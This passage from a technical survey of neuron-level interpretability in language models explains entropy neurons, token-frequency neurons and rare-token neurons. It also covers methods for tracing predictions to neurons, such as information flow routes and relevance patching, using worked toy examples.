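Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the output matrix ignores the second. The columns for "tea", "milk" and "cup" are $(4, 0)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$, and the final normalisation divides the stream vector by its length. A stream of $(2, 0)$ becomes $(1, 0)$, which gives scores of 4, 2 and 0.

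Now a neuron adds $(0, 3.46)$, whose vocabulary projection is zero for every token. But the stream vector becomes $(2, 3.46)$, which has length 4, so normalisation turns it into $(0.5, 0.87)$ and halves every score.

| | Tea | Milk | Cup | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores without the neuron | 4 | 2 | 0 | |
| Probabilities without the neuron | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.44 |
| Scores with the neuron | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
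| Probabilities with the neuron | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.83 |

The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident. The addition has to be large to have much effect. Here it is 1.73 times as long as the rest of the stream. An addition half as long as the rest would reduce the scores by only 11%.

The effect also depends on what the stream already contains. If the stream were $(2, -3.46)$, the same neuron would cancel the second coordinate and double the scores, making the model more confident. This may be why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw a higher activation lower the entropy. They also found a neuron one layer earlier whose output weights point in almost the opposite direction (a cosine of $-0.89$), and it reduced entropy on average.

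#### Directions that the output matrix ignores

Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to find such directions in real models. Here, it sorts perpendicular directions in the stream by how strongly the output matrix turns them into scores. In GPT-2 small, the strength drops almost to zero after about 755 of the 768 directions, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to the remaining dozen or so.

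Two numbers computed from the weights help to identify these neurons:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}_i = \operatorname{Var}_t\left[\frac{u_t \cdot w^{\text{out}}_i}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert w^{\text{out}}_i\rVert}\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\lVert V_0^{\top} w^{\text{out}}_i\rVert}{\lVert w^{\text{out}}_i\rVert}.$$

LogitVar is the variance of the neuron's vocabulary projection after dividing out the lengths of the vectors. $\rho$ measures how much of the neuron's output weights lies in the weakest directions, which are the columns of $V_0$. An entropy neuron has low LogitVar and high $\rho$.

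Stolfo and colleagues suspect that models leave part of the stream almost unused for prediction because of dropout, a training method that randomly sets some values to zero and so encourages redundancy. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout and found that the weakest directions were weaker in the version trained with it. However, they did not count the entropy neurons in each version as part of this comparison.

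Early searches also required large output weights, but this criterion doesn't work for every model. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found that in Llama 3 8B the neurons with low LogitVar and high $\rho$ have smaller output weights than other neurons. A neuron with small output weights can still have a large effect if its activation is high.

#### Separating the direct effect from the indirect one

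Stolfo and colleagues ablated last-layer neurons one at a time by setting each neuron's activation to its average. They then measured the absolute change in the loss, which is $-\ln p$ for the token that actually came next. To get the total effect, they recalculated the normalisation after the change. To get the direct effect, they kept the normalisation's divisor at its original value. The share of the effect that passes through normalisation is

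$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}} .$$

In the toy example, suppose the neuron's average activation is zero and the next token is "tea". Ablation raises the probability of "tea" from 66.5% to 86.7%, so the loss falls by 0.27. With the divisor held at 4, the scores don't change, so the direct effect is zero and the share is 100%.

In GPT-2 small, the total and direct effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the two effects differed substantially, and for some of these the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect passed through normalisation in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2. In Pythia and Gemma 2B, only 30–40% did, so the entropy neurons in those models mostly change individual scores directly.

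*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested the mechanism by briefly retraining GPT-2 models while replacing each normalisation with division by a constant. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the altered model. This result is almost mathematically guaranteed, because a last-layer neuron that writes in ignored directions can affect the output only through the normalisation.

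The altered model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. Disabling the entropy neurons may account for some of this, but Baroni and colleagues think the change is too large for that to be the only cause.

They also tested the common shortcut of treating the divisor as a constant when estimating a component's direct effect on the scores. For attention heads in GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the average effect. They didn't report a figure for neurons, but a vocabulary projection relies on the same shortcut.

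### Entropy neurons on repeated text

In the toy example, halving the scores raises the loss by 0.27 if the next token is "tea" but lowers it by 1.74 if it is "cup". The neuron thus raises the loss slightly when the model is right and lowers it much more when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern for the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small, number 2378 in the last layer. In one text, the model assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", which was wrong, and the neuron reduced the loss.

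The researchers also studied neuron 2378 on repeated text, where models tend to be very confident. They took passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one immediately. During the repetition, entropy and loss fell sharply and the neuron became more active. When the researchers capped its activation at its average from the first pass, entropy fell by up to another 70%. On ordinary web text containing a repeated sequence of six tokens, capping it lowered entropy by up to another 20%. The neuron therefore keeps the model from becoming as confident as it otherwise would.

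The signal comes at least partly from induction heads. These attention heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets the model copy earlier text. The researchers disabled such a head by making it attend only to the first token of the text. Disabling the strongest one reduced the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4, and disabling two more brought it close to its level on the first pass.

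When they instead replaced the strongest head's output with its average output during repetitions, the activation fell only to about 8. So the neuron seems to respond mostly to a general sign of repetition, and little to which tokens are repeated. But adding that average output during the first pass didn't activate the neuron much, so other components must contribute too.

In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found the same connection when models answer questions from documents supplied with the prompt. Disabling five induction heads made entropy neurons less active in all three models they tested. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons in the same layer hardly changed it. Developers often use high entropy as a warning that a model has made something up, but active entropy neurons can trigger that warning even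 when the model has copied the answer correctly from a document.

The evidence that these neurons help a model choose between its memory and its context is weaker. Tighidet and colleagues used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and ablated 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5. Among prompts where the model had given its remembered answer, 0.4% switched to the answer in the prompt, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Among prompts where it had given a third answer, 2.5% switched, compared with 0.3% for random neurons.

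Tighidet and colleagues always took the highest-scoring token, and dividing all scores by the same number can't change which token scores highest. Apart from any effect of a constant that some models add after rescaling, the switches must come from the neurons' small direct effects on individual scores. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the mechanism that gives entropy neurons their name.

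Chat models differ in confidence from the base models that developers train them from. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) concluded that entropy neurons can't explain this difference, because it found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, before and after the training. But it compared only the weights. The training also changes earlier layers, which could make the same neurons more or less active.

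### Token-frequency neurons

A model that knows nothing about the context can do no better than predict each token according to how common it is. Stolfo and colleagues found that the predictions of Pythia 410M do move closer to these frequencies when the model is less confident. They then looked for neurons that shift scores along this direction:

$$v_t = \ln f_t - \operatorname{mean}_s(\ln f_s),$$

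where $f_t$ is the frequency of token $t$ in the training text.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "the", "tea" and "teapot", with frequencies of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The direction $v$ is $(1, 0, -1)$. If the model's scores are $(2, 0, -2)$, it gives "the" a probability of 86.7%, which is more than its frequency. A neuron that adds $(-1, 0, 1)$ lowers the score of the common token and raises the score of the rare one. The scores become $(1, 0, -1)$, and the predicted probabilities now match the token frequencies.

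One neuron in the last layer of Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet a higher activation brings the prediction closer to the token frequencies. Someone who looked only at the neuron's projection would probably expect the opposite. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

Unlike an entropy neuron, a token-frequency neuron can also change the ranking of the tokens. If the scores were $(1, 0, 0)$, the neuron in the example would turn them into $(0, 0, 1)$ and put "teapot" first.

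The test again compares two ablations. In the second, the researchers restored the part of the scores along $v$ and measured how much of the effect disappeared. About 60% of the effect disappeared for the clearest examples in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B. In GPT-2 small, these neurons had much less influence than entropy neurons on how close predictions were to the token frequencies.

The Pythia 410M neuron's effect on confidence also depends on the text. It tends to reduce confidence on ordinary text, but capping its activation on repeated text made the model less confident.

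These neurons are easy to overlook in a word list because they change scores slightly across the whole vocabulary. The top of the list may therefore contain only obscure word fragments or a mixture of very common words. Geva and colleagues noticed groups of neurons like this in 2022. To recognise one, it helps to compare all its scores with the tokens' log frequencies.

### Neurons that matter for rare tokens

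In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) ablated last-layer neurons to see which matter most for rare words. They ranked the neurons by the average absolute change in loss on correctly spelled English words from the less frequent half of the vocabulary. Some of the most influential neurons made rare words more likely, and others made them less likely.

When each neuron's effect in Pythia 410M is plotted against its rank on logarithmic scales, about 11% of the neurons lie on a straight line. The top 1.7% lie above the continuation of that line, and the other 87% fall below it. The top neurons fit the line early in training and gradually rise above it. The gap is clearest late in training, so the group doesn't come from the random starting weights.

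A ranking always puts some neurons at the top, whether or not they are specialised, so comparing rare tokens with common ones gives better evidence of specialisation. The follow-up, *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), defined rare tokens more strictly, as the least frequent 15% after removing extremely rare ones. About 1% of neurons stood out for rare tokens, and none did for common ones. The result held in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

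The follow-up also tested whether these neurons form separate modules. Removing any one attention head had little effect on them, whereas removing all the heads in a layer reduced their activation by 45–50%, so they don't seem to depend on a dedicated head. The evidence on clustering is less clear. The neurons scored 0.27 to 0.39 on a standard measure of clustering, and random neurons scored 0.15 to 0.19. Liu and colleagues concluded that there are no distinct clusters because the difference was statistically significant in only one of five models. But the neurons scored higher than random ones in all five, which hardly supports that conclusion. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) reports a score of 0.08 for such neurons, no different from the score for random ones.

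It is also uncertain whether rare-token neurons are a separate type. In the toy example, the entropy neuron changed the loss by 0.27 for the likely token and by 1.74 for the unlikely one. Rare tokens are usually unlikely, so a neuron that only changes the model's confidence would rank high in this test even if it had nothing to do with particular rare words, and so would a token-frequency neuron. Repeating the ablation with the normalisation divisor held constant, and then with the frequency direction restored, would show how many of the top neurons still rank high.

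### Neurons that switch off attention heads

Almost all the neurons described so far in this section are in the last layer. Neurons in earlier layers can also act through attention, and Gurnee and colleagues found some that largely switch off a particular head.

An attention head can't stop attending, because its attention weights always add up to one, but it can attend to the begin-of-text token, which usually contributes very little. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, that token's output vector is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

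Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the begin-of-text token, whose output vector has length 1, and one other token, whose output vector has length 19.4. The other token then contributes a vector of length 9.7. If a neuron raises the head's score for the begin-of-text token by 2, that token gets 88% of the attention, and the other token's contribution shrinks to length 2.3.

The researchers used the weights to find candidates. A head computes its score for the begin-of-text token by multiplying the stream vector by a query matrix $W_Q$ and taking the dot product with that token's key vector $k_{\text{BOS}}$. Ignoring normalisation and a constant factor, a neuron with an activation of 1 therefore changes this score by

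$$h_i = w^{\text{out}}_i \cdot (W_Q^{\top} k_{\text{BOS}}).$$

To compare neurons, Gurnee and colleagues first scaled all output weight vectors to the same length. A neuron with a large positive $h_i$ should reduce the head's output, and one with a large negative $h_i$ should increase it.

They then tested the top-scoring neuron in layer 4 for one head in layer 5 by removing the neuron's contribution from that head's input at the current position only. When the neuron had been active, removing its contribution made the head attend less to the begin-of-text token and made the head's output vector longer, as predicted. They found the expected effects in five more examples. These tests measure only what the head does, so finding out how much the model's predictions depend on it would require an ordinary ablation.

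### What to check before calling a neuron uninformative

An unreadable word list is a reason to run further tests. Most of these tests need only the model's weights, so they take little enough compute to run on every neuron.

| Check | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Length of what the neuron adds, compared with the length of the stream | Whether it is large enough to affect normalisation |
| LogitVar and $\rho$ | Entropy neurons |
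| Correlation between all the projection scores and log token frequency | Token-frequency neurons |
| $h_i$ for the heads in later layers | Neurons that turn attention heads up or down |
| Dot products with the input weights of later neurons | Effects through later feedforward blocks |
| Ablation with everything after the neuron recalculated | The total effect by any route |

The first and last checks also require text. If ablation has a clear effect, repeating the ablation with the normalisation divisor held constant shows how much of the effect depends on normalisation. Random neurons from the same layer provide the baseline for every check.

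For the ablation, it is best to average absolute changes in the loss. An entropy neuron raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others, so the signed changes can average close to zero even if the neuron affects every prediction. It also helps to look separately at correct and incorrect predictions, rare tokens and repeated passages, since ordinary text may contain few of the cases in which the neuron matters. A small effect still doesn't show that the neuron is unimportant, because a near-duplicate may do the same thing or later layers may compensate for its absence. The next step is to ablate similar neurons together.

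## Tracing one prediction back to the neurons behind it

The methods described so far show what a neuron does across many texts, but explaining a single prediction means finding the neurons that mattered on one text. Even the smallest OPT model has 36,864 neurons at every token position, so tracing a prediction requires a way to score them all and a test of whether the highest-scoring neurons produced the output.

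### Direct contributions to a token's score

The simplest trace multiplies the neuron's activation on this text by the predicted token's score in the neuron's vocabulary projection. For neuron $i$ and token $t$, the direct contribution is

$$c_i(t) = a_i\,(u_t \cdot w^{\text{out}}_i).$$

Suppose a model predicts "tea", with "milk" as the runner-up. As before, their columns in the output matrix are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Three neurons are active.

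| Neuron | Activation | Output weights | Added to "tea" | Added to "milk" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Q | 5 | (1, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| R | 0.5 | (−1, −2) | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2 |

Q has the largest activation and adds the most to "tea". But it adds just as much to "milk", so it doesn't help the model choose between them. Ferrando and colleagues also describe a version that uses the difference between two tokens' scores. By that measure, P is the main neuron behind "tea" and R works against it. This ranking depends on the comparison token, so it could change with a third word.

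Like vocabulary projections, direct contributions leave out effects through later layers. Suppose Q is in an earlier layer than P, and P has input weights $(1, 0)$ and a bias of $-3$. If nothing else affects the first coordinate, Q's output gives P its activation of $5 - 3 = 2$. Switching Q off reduces P's activation to zero, so "tea" loses the 4 points that P had given it over "milk". Q's direct contribution to the difference is zero, but its total effect is 4. Many neurons in the models that Oh and colleagues trained affect predictions through later layers in this way.

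Ablation measures a neuron's total effect on the prediction. Activation patching, a related method, replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on a second text, such as "The parent" for "The parents". If the replacement moves the model from "are" towards "is", the neuron helps to convey the subject's number. But each neuron at each position requires a separate run, or 368,640 runs for a ten-token sentence in the smallest OPT model. Patching also requires a suitable second text, and later layers may compensate for the change.

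### Information flow routes

In *Information Flow Routes* (2024), Ferrando and Voita, who also worked on the OPT neuron study, propose a way to trace a prediction without interventions. Every vector in the residual stream is a sum, so they look for the terms that make up most of it.

1. Start with the stream vector at the last position, after the last layer.
2. Split it into the vectors that sum to it. After a feedforward block, these are the block's output and the stream vector from before the block. After an attention block, they are the earlier stream vector and one vector for each combination of attention head and source position.
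3. Score each of these vectors by how close it is to the sum.
4. Keep those with a score above a threshold, move down to the stream vectors they came from, and repeat until the trace reaches the embeddings.

If $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, the score of $z_j$ is

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{prox}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{prox}(z_k, y)}, \qquad \text{prox}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\ 0\right),$$

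where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates.

For example, the vectors $(3, 1)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$ add up to $(3, 2)$, which has length 5 by this measure. Their distances from the sum are 1, 3 and 6, so their proximities are 4, 2 and 0, and their scores are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Ferrando and Voita used a threshold of 0.04 for an example from GPT-2 small. With that threshold, the trace keeps the first two vectors and continues from their sources.

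The third vector drops out even though the sum would have been $(4, 2)$ without it. The score is higher for vectors that resemble the sum, so a vector that cancels part of the stream can score zero. This is a drawback for studying suppression, which most of OPT's token detectors seem to perform.

#### What the routes showed

Earlier researchers had used patching to find the attention heads that GPT-2 small needs to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". The routes Ferrando and Voita found ran largely through the same heads. They also included several heads that patching had missed, which disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. These heads perform general functions that both kinds of sentence need, so comparing the two can't reveal them.

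A second task shows how much patching depends on the comparison text. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should predict a number above 32. In the comparison sentences of an earlier patching study, the first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads matter for both the original and the comparison sentences, because after 01 the model still has to avoid 00. When they used 00 instead, the heads that compare numbers became less important. They conclude that patching results are subjective. Subtracting one text's route results from another's has the same problem, but researchers can also trace the routes for a single text.

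The method needs only one forward pass. It took 5 seconds on 50 sentences of the "Mary and John" type, while the published figure for ACDC, an automated patching algorithm, is 8 minutes. This speed let Ferrando and Voita trace predictions on 1,000 ordinary sentences in Llama 2 7B. Heads that attend to the previous token, and heads that join the pieces of a word, were among the most important in their layers. Some heads that mattered little on ordinary text were among the most important for addition. At the first full stop in a text, almost every block between the first and last few layers had near-zero importance. For later tokens, this position functioned much like the begin-of-text token, even when the full stop was part of "St." and didn't end a sentence.

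The method is faster because it skips the causal test. A high score means that a vector makes up much of the next vector, but the prediction might be the same without it. The score also doesn't take the predicted token into account. Neuron Q's output could score highly because it makes up most of the stream, although it favours neither "tea" nor "milk" directly. The method treats each feedforward block as a single unit, which is partly why these blocks usually score higher than individual heads.

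#### The LM Transparency Tool

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) extended the routes to single neurons in an interactive program. The program draws the important routes for a chosen prediction. Clicking on a feedforward block shows the neurons that contributed most at that step, and selecting a neuron shows the tokens it promotes and suppresses. Earlier tools listed the neurons with the largest activations, which can include neurons whose output weights are too small to matter.

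In one example from OPT 125M, the feedforward block in layer 10 promotes numbers above 32 after a text mentions a war that began in 1732. In another, neurons in layer 5 suppress the input token, as OPT's token detectors do. These examples illustrate the tool, but the paper includes no ablations that test whether the listed neurons caused the predictions.

Tufanov and colleagues say the tool is 100 times faster than typical patching-based alternatives. That figure comes from the ACDC comparison, where the task timed was finding routes through heads and blocks, not analyzing individual neurons. The tool supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and its developers tested it on models of up to 30 billion parameters.

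### How to judge a trace

Researchers call the set of components that a trace selects a circuit. To test one, they ablate parts of the model and measure how far the correct token stays ahead of a wrong one. Let $m(M)$ be the average lead in the full model $M$, $m(C)$ the lead when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated, $m(\bar{C})$ the lead when only the circuit is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ the lead when everything is ablated. Then

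$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Suppose the lead is 5 in the full model and 1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 4.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If ablating the circuit leaves a lead of 1.4, its completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

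Faithfulness and completeness are both needed because models contain duplicate neurons. Suppose two neurons respond to plural subjects and either is enough for the right verb. A circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. Ablating that circuit has no effect because the other neuron is still enough for the right verb, so its completeness is also 1, the same as for an empty circuit. Faithfulness can also rise above 1 if the circuit leaves out neurons that work against the correct answer, as neuron R does.

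The results also depend on what replaces the ablated activations. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 3 after plural subjects and 1 after singular ones. On a plural sentence, zero ablation sets it to 0, mean ablation sets it to 2 if the data are balanced, and using the value from the matching singular sentence sets it to 1. Using the singular value pushes the model towards the wrong verb.

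Zero and mean ablation can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a neuron belongs in the circuit. Suppose neuron K has an activation of 4 on every sentence, and a later neuron has the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(p + k - 4)$, where $k$ is K's activation and $p$ is 2 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one. Mean ablation leaves K at 4, so nothing changes and K isn't part of the circuit. With zero ablation, the later neuron never fires, so the model can't distinguish plural from singular and K looks essential. Mean ablation is better for finding where the model represents the subject's number, while zero ablation shows what the computation needs to run at all. However, setting neurons to zero may put the model in a state that never occurs on real text.

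### Scoring all neurons with one backward pass

Ablating every neuron in turn is too slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. A single backward pass gives the slope of the lead with respect to every neuron's activation, including effects through later layers. Multiplying a neuron's slope by the change ablation would make to its activation gives an estimate of the ablation's effect on the lead.

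The estimate can be far off if a later neuron crosses its threshold. In the earlier example, each extra unit of Q's activation raises P's activation by one and the lead of "tea" by two. The slope is 2, so the estimated effect of reducing Q from 5 to 0 is 10, but the true effect is 4. If we measure the slope with Q already off, both the slope and the estimate are 0. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the slope over several steps between the two values. Here the slope is 0 up to an activation of 3 and 2 after that, so the average is 0.8 and the estimate is 4. But this takes a backward pass for every step.

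Arora and colleagues used relevance patching (RelP), which they developed at the same time as another group. RelP needs only one backward pass. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but holds some quantities fixed when computing gradients.

| Part of the model | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | The divisor stays fixed |
| Swish, $z/(1+e^{-z})$ | The factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ stays fixed |
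| Attention | The attention weights stay fixed |
| Product inside a gated neuron | The slope is halved |

The score of a neuron with activation $a_i$ is then

$$\text{RelP}_i = \left(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\right)\frac{\partial m_{\text{fixed}}(x)}{\partial a_i},$$

averaged over pairs of an original sentence $x$ and a counterfactual sentence $x'$.

The halving prevents double counting. Suppose a gated neuron has a gate product of 2 and a linear product of 3. Swish turns 2 into 1.76, so the activation is 5.3. With the Swish factor fixed, multiplying each product by its slope gives 5.3 for the gate and 5.3 for the linear product, twice the activation in total. Halving makes the credit add up to 5.3 again. This keeps the total constant from layer to layer, as long as there are no bias terms, and Llama's feedforward blocks have none. (In the example with P and Q, where the error comes from a bias,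 RelP would also give 10.)

RelP holds the normalisation divisor and the attention weights fixed, so it doesn't measure a neuron's effects through them. It could therefore give very low scores to entropy neurons and to neurons that switch off attention heads.

RelP also requires choosing which sentence to compute the slopes on. Arora and colleagues use the original sentence, whereas *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the counterfactual one, to estimate the effect of inserting the original activations there. As with Q, this choice can change a neuron's score, so a report of RelP scores should state which sentence was used.

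#### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence opening, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with the distant "athlete". For each kind, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They then built circuits from the highest-scoring neurons and tested these circuits on 40 other pairs with mean ablation.

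The hundredfold difference in circuit size between neurons and output coordinates, mentioned earlier, already appeared with integrated gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. A neuron that appears at two positions counts twice, and the model has 458,752 neurons at each position. RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost every comparison, although it used one backward pass instead of ten.

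The researchers also built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders that another group had trained on the same model. With integrated gradients, the feature circuits were still somewhat smaller than the neuron circuits. With RelP, the two were about the same size when the autoencoders had been trained on the feedforward blocks' outputs. Results for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters were similar. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because their baseline was the blocks' output coordinates rather than the neurons.

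The 200 neurons rely on the rest of the model to produce the verb. Mean ablation sets every other neuron to its average activation for this type of sentence, which may already indicate to later layers that a verb should come next. The circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural. When the researchers scored neurons without counterfactual sentences and tested the circuits with zero ablation, neuron activations still gave the smallest circuits and RelP did better than integrated gradients.

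Many of the selected neurons have functions that fit the task. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the high-scoring neurons at "secretaries" are mostly in middle layers, and one of them fires on plural nouns in several languages. At the last position, the highest-scoring neurons are in very late layers, including one that fires before forms of "be".

A full explanation also needs the connections between neurons, and these are much less sparse. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and scored up to 500,000 connections per example. The best version of RelP needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8, which makes the graph too large for a person to read.

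RelP's advantage is also less clear for larger components. One benchmark traces circuits through whole heads and feedforward blocks in Llama 3.1. Its score is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. RelP and a method that uses ordinary gradients both averaged 0.08 over five tasks, while information flow routes averaged 0.59 and randomly chosen circuits 0.74. On the "Mary and John" task, the routes scored 0.83, worse than random. The benchmark replaces ablated activations with those from counterfactual examples, so it rewards finding what distinguishes two texts, whereas the routes include everything that contributes to one text. Even so, these scores are a strong reason not to treat the routes as a causal explanation.

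#### From Dallas to Austin

The agreement test shows that a small circuit can be enough, but it doesn't show whether the circuit's parts correspond to steps of reasoning. To study this, Arora and colleagues gave the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering in two steps means going from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin.

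The researchers had no counterfactual questions, so they multiplied each slope by the activation. They kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely tokens. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. They picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". An earlier study had found the same six groups in a different model, using specially trained substitutes for the feedforward blocks.

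The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between $-4$ and 4. This could change the top prediction for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. This shows that the neurons can control the answer, but the test made success easier. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and picked a factor for each group, and a factor of $-4$ produces activations far outside the normal range.

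A stricter test varied only one neuron across the whole set of questions: neuron 8079 in layer 23, which had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. Varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. This is good evidence that the model has a separate step from state to capital, and that this neuron is important to it.

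Scoring against a baseline of zero can give a high score to a neuron like K, which is always active and would get no score in a comparison with a similar sentence. Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand because these were active on every dataset and at many positions. They considered the neurons uninformative about the task, though the model may still need them.

#### When a neuron's description misses its role

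The same researchers traced 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. For every possible last digit of the sum, they found a neuron whose score separated sums with that digit from the rest. Neuron 10677 in layer 21, for instance, mattered almost only when the sum ended in 1. Its score was higher for a random sum ending in 1 than for a random sum with a different last digit in 99.9% of cases. As a check, they looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which decimal addition doesn't require, and found none.

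The automatic description of neuron 10677 was about the word "and" before lists. It was based on the texts that activate the neuron, not on what the neuron does in addition problems. A list of a neuron's strongest activations can miss a role that tracing reveals. This also makes the selection of the 23 neurons in the Dallas example less reliable, since it relied on the same kind of description.

Hundreds of neurons per question are still too many to sort by hand, so the same team automated that work in a follow-up, *ADAG* (2026). Their system traces a neuron circuit with RelP, groups the neurons by their attribution profiles, and writes a description of each group.

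### Tracing a neuron instead of a prediction

The starting point of a trace can also be another neuron. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, investigated how many earlier components determine whether a given neuron fires. The neuron's input is a sum, so its dot product with the stream splits into one term for each earlier neuron, each coordinate of the attention outputs before their final matrix, and the embeddings. The relevance of an earlier component $s$ to neuron $i$ is the variance of its term:

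$$R_{s \to i} = (w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot u_s)^2 \, \operatorname{Var}(\hat{c}_s),$$

where $u_s$ is now the component's output vector and $\hat{c}_s$ its activation after normalisation.

| Earlier neuron | Dot product | Variance of its activation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.006 |

Neuron 3 has the best-matched output weights, but its activation hardly ever changes, so it can't explain why the later neuron fires on some tokens and not on others. The ranking doesn't depend on the text, so it can show which earlier components usually matter but not which ones caused a particular firing.

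Knittel and Pfister kept the top-ranked components, set the rest to their mean values, and checked whether the later neuron still became active at the right times. They tested every neuron in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B. With 5% of earlier components kept, most layers scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neurons depended most on the layers just before them. In the first layer, keeping 1% was nearly enough, because the embeddings supply most of the input.

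A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small has about 43,000 components before it, so 5% is still over 2,100. Fewer of these matter on any one token, because most are inactive. In one test, Knittel and Pfister also replaced all but the top 5% of activations among the earlier neurons with an average value, and the results hardly changed. If one in twenty of the 2,100 components is active at a time, about 100 remain.

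They then applied the selections to all neurons in all layers at once, so that errors could accumulate. Perplexity stayed close to normal at moderate levels. The advantage over keeping the most variable components shrank at levels of 5% to 10% in the two smaller GPT-2 models, around 15% in the larger ones, and 15% to 25% in Qwen, a gated model. These tests show that the selected components are sufficient on average, but not that they are necessary. An average over ordinary text can also hide failures on particular tasks.

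### Following one circuit through training

All the traces so far describe finished models. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used RelP to follow subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia 1B and ten runs of Pythia 410M. The sentences they used had a phrase between subject and verb, as in "The key to the cabinet is".

The models learned agreement within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, and their accuracy changed little after that, but the circuits kept changing. At the subject's position, the number of neurons needed to account for half of the behaviour generally fell until about halfway through training, though not smoothly. In Pythia 1B, the number was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two of the smaller runs, it rose sharply when training became unstable. But the same neurons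 kept recurring, and 18 of the 21 from step 18,000 were still in the circuit at the end of training.

The attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb changed more. In Pythia 1B, two heads in layer 15 carried most of this information early in training, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Many neurons that had worked through one of the earlier heads now worked through the new one. No model had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. A correct trace of a single checkpoint can therefore describe an arrangement that later training replaces, even if the model's accuracy stays the same.

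For the final Pythia 1B model, Yao and colleagues reduced the circuit to 18 neurons and one head. Ten neurons at the subject's position respond to plural subjects. The head carries the information to the last position, where eight neurons affect the choice of verb. Some of those eight push against the correct form, as neuron R does.

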